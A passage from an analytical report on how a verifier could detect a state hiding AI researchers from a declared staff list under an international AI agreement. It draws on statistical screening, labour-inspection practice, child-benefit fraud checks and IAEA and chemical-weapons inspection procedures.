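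Results have been worse without a purpose-built survey. Hammond and colleagues tried to estimate England's population from administrative records alone. They compared hospital records with a dataset built from tax, benefit and education files. They had removed other health records from that dataset because the two health sources depended on each other. The estimates were too high for most groups. With a national patient register in place of the hospital records, the estimate for women of working age was about 15% too high. Deleting doubtful entries made the hospital-based estimates too low for most ages, and a long search found no single cause. The ONS (2026) has since decided not to use population estimates based on administrative data as its official figures.

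Estimates of trafficking victims are a closer parallel, since somebody is hiding the people being counted. The British government estimated that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery in 2013. Police, councils, charities and others had reported 2,744 people, of whom only 221 were on more than one list. Silverman (2019), who produced the official estimate, found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* that a small proportion of possible statistical models gave rather different answers. When Binette and Steorts very slightly changed one setting in a later version of the method, the range widened from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000.

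They also tested such methods on cases with a known answer, for example by using the other organisations' lists to estimate how many people the councils had reported. The best method's 95% ranges contained the true number about 90% of the time, which is encouraging. But everyone in those tests had already come to some organisation's attention, and the hidden sixty have avoided that.

More lists help up to a point. With three, statisticians can measure how strongly each pair of lists is related, but they still have to make an untestable assumption about the people who appear on none of them. In one model that Binette and Steorts examined, adding a third list reduced the error considerably, but adding three more made little difference. Even with ten sources, the estimate would still be 3,000 if the state kept its team out of all of them.

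Random inspections would be harder for the state to anticipate. But if the verifier visited 500 of the country's 10,000 technical employers, it would have only a 5% chance of choosing the institute where all sixty work.

### Weighing several clues

To test a claim about one person, a verifier can weigh evidence as record-linkage software does, with a *likelihood ratio*. This is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The verifier multiplies the odds of the claim before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it.

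In the invented state, 225 people with online profiles have left the declared AI companies. Of these, 45 are hidden researchers and 180 are not, so the odds that any one of them is hidden start at 1 to 4. Three clues from earlier examples apply to all of the hidden researchers but only some of the others.

| Clue | Share of the 180 others it fits | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Published nothing for a year | 60% | 1.7 |
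| Did not visit the neighbouring country for two years | 36% | 2.8 |
| Added no new employer to their profile for a year | 20% | 5 |

If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply to about 23. Someone who fits all three then has odds of 23 to 4, or an 85% chance, of belonging to the hidden team. About eight innocent people would fit all three.

The clues are probably not independent. Someone who joins a secretive trading firm may stop publishing, skip conferences and neglect their profile, all because of the job. At the extreme, all 36 innocent people with outdated profiles also neither publish nor travel. All three clues then fit 36 innocent people instead of eight, and the chance falls to 56%, because the first two clues add nothing to the third. To combine dependent clues correctly, the verifier has to ask how common the second clue is among innocent people who already fit the first.

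Treating the records as independent can also make a dishonest state look honest. Suppose five domestic records each support a job claim, and each is three times as likely to do so if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the five ratios gives 243. But if one ministry can alter all five records, a state that falsifies one will falsify the others to match, and the combined ratio is only 3.

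Testing the records in honest countries would not reveal this dependence. Clerical errors in a tax file and a pension file may be unrelated there, but a dishonest state would coordinate its false entries. The verifier therefore cannot rely on past error rates and has to judge who could change each record.

The value of the perfect overlap between the list and the second source depends on a similar judgement. If those 800 people were a random sample of 3,060, the chance of drawing none of the sixty hidden staff would be about one in 100 million, and the overlap would be almost conclusive evidence of honesty. But if the verifier thinks a cheating state would have a 70% chance of keeping its hidden staff out of the source, the overlap is only about 1.4 times as likely with an honest state as with a cheating one. A verifier who began with a 20% suspicion of cheating would lower it only to about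 15%.

### Thirty true leads among 280

A likelihood ratio of 100 may not be enough when a verifier searches a large population. Suppose 50,000 people in the invented state have skills like those of AI staff but are properly absent from the list, and a screening method flags half of the hidden team and 0.5% of everyone else.

It produces 30 true leads and 250 false ones. Being flagged raises a person's odds of belonging to the team a hundredfold, from about 1:830 to 1:8, but still only about one flagged person in nine belongs to it.

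The total number of flags would not show whether the state was cheating either. If the false-flag rate were 0.56% instead of 0.5%, an honest state would also produce 280 flags. Few verifiers could measure their false-flag rate precisely enough to tell the two rates apart.

An agreement could enlarge the pool of innocent people. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Most of today's researchers would then be using the same skills in other work.

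A second check can greatly reduce the number of false leads if it is independent of the first. A check that cleared nine in ten innocent people and wrongly cleared one in five hidden researchers would cut the false leads from 250 to 25 and the true ones from 30 to 24. If both checks relied on publications and online profiles, many more false leads would remain.

The verifier could also set a stricter threshold, because it needs only one confirmed omission. A method that flagged 10% of the team and 0.02% of everyone else would produce six true leads and ten false ones. It would miss 54 hidden researchers, but investigators could study all 16 cases closely.

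### Looking for a group

Those 30 true leads all point to people at the same institute, whereas the 250 false ones have no common employer. A verifier that sorts the flags by employer may therefore find the team without being sure about any individual.

For simplicity, suppose the 50,000 innocent people work for about 830 employers with 60 such staff each. A 0.5% false-flag rate gives an average of 0.3 flags per employer. By chance, about three employers would have three or more flags, and there is about a 1 in 75 chance that any employer would have five or more. Thirty flags at one institute would be obvious, and even a poor method that flagged only a tenth of the team would probably produce about six flags.

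This calculation assumes that false flags are unrelated, but one bank's ban on publishing could produce 30 at once. If the verifier sorted the flags by employer, however, it would have perhaps a dozen secretive employers to ask about instead of 280 individuals, and it could visit them. It would also need less personal information at first, because it could begin with counts and ask for names only where a count is unusual.

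If the state divided the team among twenty employers, the verifier could look for other connections between people, such as having left the same laboratory in the same month or having written papers together. Each additional way of grouping people makes a coincidence more likely, so the verifier should choose its groupings before looking at the data. Dividing the team also has a drawback for the state, because people who work together still need to meet or communicate.

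### Fewer people, more AI agents

All these calculations assume a hidden team of sixty. AI systems now do much of the work such a team would do, so a future project may need fewer people.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in November 2026. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

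These figures do not show how many researchers a project could do without. An agent's workday may be worth more or less than a person's, and people still choose many of the questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. That was in the summer, and agents have improved since.

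This is how the figures change if agents let ten people do the work of sixty.

| Check | Team of 60 | Team of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered persons on the state's list | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Chance that a random quarter of all covered persons includes nobody from the team | About 1 in 30 million | About 1 in 18 |
| True leads beside 250 false ones, if the method flags half the team | 30 | 5 |
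| Chance that 150 random checks find a false entry, if the state lists the whole team under false jobs | 95% | 40% |

Automation may also lead declared companies to cut staff, and this would add innocent people to the group the verifier has to search. A shorter staff list would then be as ambiguous as a shorter list of model credits.

Other data could help show whether AI has replaced the missing staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how the company uses its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. If a company's staff fell by half while its spending on computing for research doubled, automation would be a plausible explanation. If staff fell and nothing else changed, the verifier would have better reason to ask where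 the missing staff went.

AI agents have no payroll entries, visas or former colleagues. Scher points out that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially when they can run on consumer hardware. A project that replaces people with AI becomes harder to find through staff records but may become easier to find through hardware checks, because larger numbers of capable agents need more chips. Monitoring AI systems closely also raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

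For now, personnel records may still help detect a secret project with a small staff. If AI agents can do the engineering but still need people to direct the research, the project would recruit experienced researchers, who tend to have long publication records and well-known colleagues. If agents learn to direct the research too, a state could run a secret project with a handful of people who have never worked in AI, and a complete list of its AI researchers would be almost no help in finding the project.

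## What should happen when the records and the list disagree?

The first sign of a hidden team, whether it has sixty members or ten, will probably be a small mismatch, such as a former AI researcher missing from the list or a listed engineer missing from every payroll. Each mismatch should start an inquiry, but most have innocent causes, so the verifier should not conclude that the declaring state is cheating until it has ruled out its own mistakes and heard the state's explanation.

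Labour inspectors follow a similar routine when they search records for undeclared workers, and so do arms inspectors when a state's declaration conflicts with other evidence.

### How labour inspectors choose cases

Spain's labour inspectorate has used a set of programs called the Anti-Fraud Tool since 2015. According to *Toolkit on Risk Assessments for more efficient inspections* (Stefanov, Mineva and Karaboev, 2019), the central office runs fraud models on data from the tax, social security and employment agencies, and prepares a file on each employer it selects. A regional head opens a case and assigns an inspector, who reports the result. The central office then uses the results to test its models.

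Latvia's tax service gives companies risk points. One rule applies to companies with a large turnover that pay more than half their staff below the national average. A high score means only that a case may need an audit. Lithuania sorts cases into green (ignore), yellow (monitor) and red (check). Stefanov and colleagues advise that the inspectorate, not the software, should decide whether to inspect. A verifier of AI staff could score employers in the same way, but it would look for salaries that are too high for the job title.

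In Belgium, all social security institutions use the same identification number for each person, which avoids most problems with matching names. De Wispelaere, Pacolet and colleagues (2017), in *Data Mining for More Efficient Enforcement*, recommend that inspectors report bad records to the agency that supplied them, so that the same error does not return every year. A verifier should do this too, but only after closing the inquiry, to avoid warning a cheating state.

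### What counts as a hit

France publishes results for both targeted and random checks, and the difference is large.

| French checks for undeclared work | Result | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random, general campaign | Fraud or an irregularity | 6.2% |
| Targeted, 2017 | A demand for unpaid contributions | Nearly 87% |
| Targeted, 2023 (6,090 checks) | A demand for unpaid contributions | 83% |
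| Targeted, Lorraine region, 2024 (209 checks) | A demand concerning hidden employees | 31% |

The 2017 figure comes from a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, and the 2023 figure from Le Journal du Gers. The Lorraine numbers come from a later answer to the Assemblée nationale. Lorraine's lower share probably reflects a narrower definition of success more than worse targeting. A verifier that reported its hit rate would have to say whether a hit meant a clerical error, a false entry or a hidden researcher.

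Random checks have blind spots too. According to *Observatoire du travail dissimulé* (2023), a report by HCFiPS, the French council on social security funding, inspectors mostly draw workplaces from a register of employers, so they miss firms that never registered. They visit only workplaces with fewer than 50 employees and look mainly for staff whom the employer has not declared at all. The invented state's institute, with sixty researchers, is too large to be visited. It would pass a visit anyway, because it declares all of them, under false job titles.

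Even so, De Wispelaere and colleagues want inspectors to keep doing some random checks, which can reveal new kinds of fraud and show whether the targeting works. Albania chooses 70% of its labour inspections with a risk model and 30% at random, according to eTrade for all. If a similar share of checks on AI employers were random, a state could not shield an institute from inspection just by learning the verifier's rules.

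French officials also distinguish fraud, which is intentional, from error. The council's *Note annuelle de suivi et d’évaluation des fraudes sociales* (2026) estimates fraud at €14 billion but leaves out the very large sums that drivers and couriers on online platforms fail to declare, because many of them may not understand the rules. A state that omits its data-centre technicians because it misread the definition of AI staff has made the same kind of mistake. The verifier should correct the list first and consider intent separately.

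### Families who had not emigrated

A British scheme shows how much harm officials can do by acting on a mismatch too early. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which parents usually lose if they move abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used travel records to look for parents who had left.

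In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned the names of those who, according to airline data, had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then looked for signs that each person still had a job in Britain. This payroll check removed 12% of the cases before HMRC contacted anyone. Of all the matches HMRC investigated, 54% were ineligible claims.

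HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 with temporary staff who lacked the experience to make the payroll check, so it moved that check to the end of the process. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped each family's payments before the family could reply. Parents who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

This time only 38% of the cases were ineligible. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, but the missing payroll check certainly brought more innocent families into the scheme. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* puts the number who wrongly lost payments at about 13,700. Some had booked flights they never took, and others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home by road from the Republic, which left no record of their return.

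HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored. Parents now have a month to reply before payments stop, and HMRC at first opened no more than 50 new cases a week.

If an AI researcher is wrongly flagged, their own government might suspend them, take their passport or suspect them of talking to foreigners. An agreement should therefore forbid penalizing anyone because of an open inquiry, although the verifier could do little to enforce this inside the declaring state.

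### How arms inspectors handle a discrepancy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides the agency's evidence into what the state declares, what inspectors find, and everything else, including public sources and information from other governments. Analysts compare all three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

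Software collects the public material, including news, scientific papers and social media posts, twice a day. It tags each item by country and predicts how relevant it is, but an analyst has to confirm or discard it. This takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI that would include papers, conference proceedings and patents, and says researchers could build it without any state's consent. A version that tracked named staff should not be public, because it could be used as a list of targets.

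If sources conflict, the IAEA must give the state a chance to explain. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, the agency normally does this before it asks to visit a site. It can ask for access first if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared sites that might hold the resulting waste. The IAEA asked for explanations, then for access, and in February 1993 demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations.

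The Chemical Weapons Convention sets firmer deadlines. A state with doubts about another can question it directly, and the other must answer within ten days. The doubting state can also send its question through the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, which passes it on within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the council can have experts examine the evidence. If the doubts remain unresolved after 60 days, the doubting state can request a special session of all members.

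The doubting state can also demand a challenge inspection at any point. The council can block it within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. No state used this power in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a challenge is a public accusation that may turn out to be wrong. Inspections of AI employers should therefore include routine ones, so that a visit is not in itself an accusation.

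### A sequence for AI staff

An agreement on AI staff could combine these procedures. The ten-day deadlines below follow the chemical weapons convention, and the five days for an inspection match its 12 hours' notice plus 108 hours. The other two deadlines are suggestions.

| Step | When to take it | What would close the case | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the match | After any mismatch | Another identifier or a different kind of record explains it | 7 days |
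| Ask the declaring state | The mismatch survives the recheck | An explanation that fits a record the state does not control | 10 days |
| Request a document | No outside record supports the explanation | A contract, permit or similar document from before the question | 10 days |
| Interview the person or employer | The document conflicts with other evidence, or several cases lead to one employer | The person can describe the declared job in detail | 14 days |
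| Inspect the workplace | The interview fails, or the state refuses it | Inspectors see staff doing the declared work | 5 days |

A case that went through every step would take 46 days, but most should end much sooner. If the state says that a former researcher has moved to Canada and Canadian tax records show a job there, the verifier can close the case at the second step without troubling the researcher.

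The verifier should be able to skip steps, as the IAEA can. If thirty flags point to the same institute, asking about them one by one would give the state weeks to move the team. The verifier should go straight to an inspection, but still hear the state's explanation before reaching a conclusion. For isolated cases, it could mix its questions with others whose answers it already knows. This would make it harder for the state to tell whom the verifier suspects, and would test whether the state answers truthfully.

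An agreement should let people bring a lawyer of their choice to interviews but keep their employer and the state out of the room. By March 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted the inspectors' terms. Others wanted a witness or a tape recorder, perhaps to prove to their own government that they had revealed nothing.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation, and note that inspectors may also presume that a state which refuses is hiding a more serious violation. The first rule is sensible, because otherwise a state could stop any inquiry without penalty. The presumption is riskier. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years and could not document the destruction of its old weapons, but American searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A verifier should therefore be able to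 report that a case is unresolved because the state would not cooperate, without saying that the person in question works on a secret project.

To report a confirmed omission, it should establish who the person is, what covered work they did and when, and include the state's reply.

### Who should do the checking

Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, which a state can do without its rival's help, from cooperative verification, which requires both to take part. A state can carry out the first two steps of the sequence with little or no cooperation from its rival, but it needs that cooperation for the last two.

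| Verifier | Access | Trust | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states' agencies | Their own visa, border and intelligence files, but not the declaring state's payrolls | Low, since each side will suspect the other of spying | Highest, because the recipient may itself want to misuse the names |
| International secretariat | Whatever the agreement grants, plus what states choose to share | Higher if both sides accept its staff and methods | Moderate, with one valuable store of data and staff from many countries |
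| Neutral third party | Only what both sides hand over | High until one side stops considering it neutral | Lower if few people see the names, though a small body may be easier to hack |

A secretariat is probably the best choice to run inquiries, with rival states supplying leads from their own files. The IAEA uses foreign intelligence in this way. A secretariat that relied entirely on one side's leads would look like that side's agent, but in the North Korean case the IAEA had its own samples as well as the American photographs.

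It should also employ its staff directly. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s depended on experts whom governments lent and paid. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The UN replaced the commission that year with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

Neutral states have struggled as inspectors when one side no longer wanted to be checked. After the Korean War, officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia monitored ports for new weapons. The American-led command accused the North of evading the inspections and ended them in the South in 1956. A neutral party would be more useful in a narrower job, such as running encrypted comparisons of the lists or hearing appeals against the secretariat's findings.

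### Flooding the verifier

A state could try to defeat the procedure by making it too slow. It might enter the wrong legal employer for 1,500 of its 3,000 staff and then correct each mistake. At HMRC's pace of 50 new cases a week, the verifier would need 30 weeks just to open a case on each one.

The verifier could draw 100 of the 1,500 cases at random and examine them closely, rather than investigate every one. If all 100 were harmless, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the 1,500 were false. That could still mean 45 false entries, so sampling alone is not enough. The agreement could also set a limit on errors, perhaps 10% of the list. A state that exceeded the limit would have to submit a corrected list within a month, and a second failure would be a violation whatever the cause.

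Flooding is less effective at hiding people whom the state has left off the list. The verifier finds them through papers, old profiles and foreign visa files, where the state cannot easily create thousands of false leads. If the verifier has separate staff for these cases, errors in the list will not delay the search for them.

A state could also answer every question with a new document. Syria did something similar after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Inspectors began questioning its declaration the following year, and Syria amended it at least 17 times. After a decade, the inspectors had settled only 7 of the 26 issues they had raised. When the government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors visit sites that the old government had never declared.

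Stricter rules on evidence would have made this harder. The verifier could accept only documents that existed before it asked its question, and move to an interview after two unsatisfactory answers. It can test whether a document existed earlier if the state committed to its files in advance. New documents can also help the verifier, because each false detail is something it can check, as in Sokolov's visa application.

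The inspectors in Syria never accepted the declaration as complete, but they could not make the government tell the truth. Deadlines would not have changed that, though they would have let the inspectors report much earlier that the government's answers were inadequate. The other members would then have had to decide what to do.
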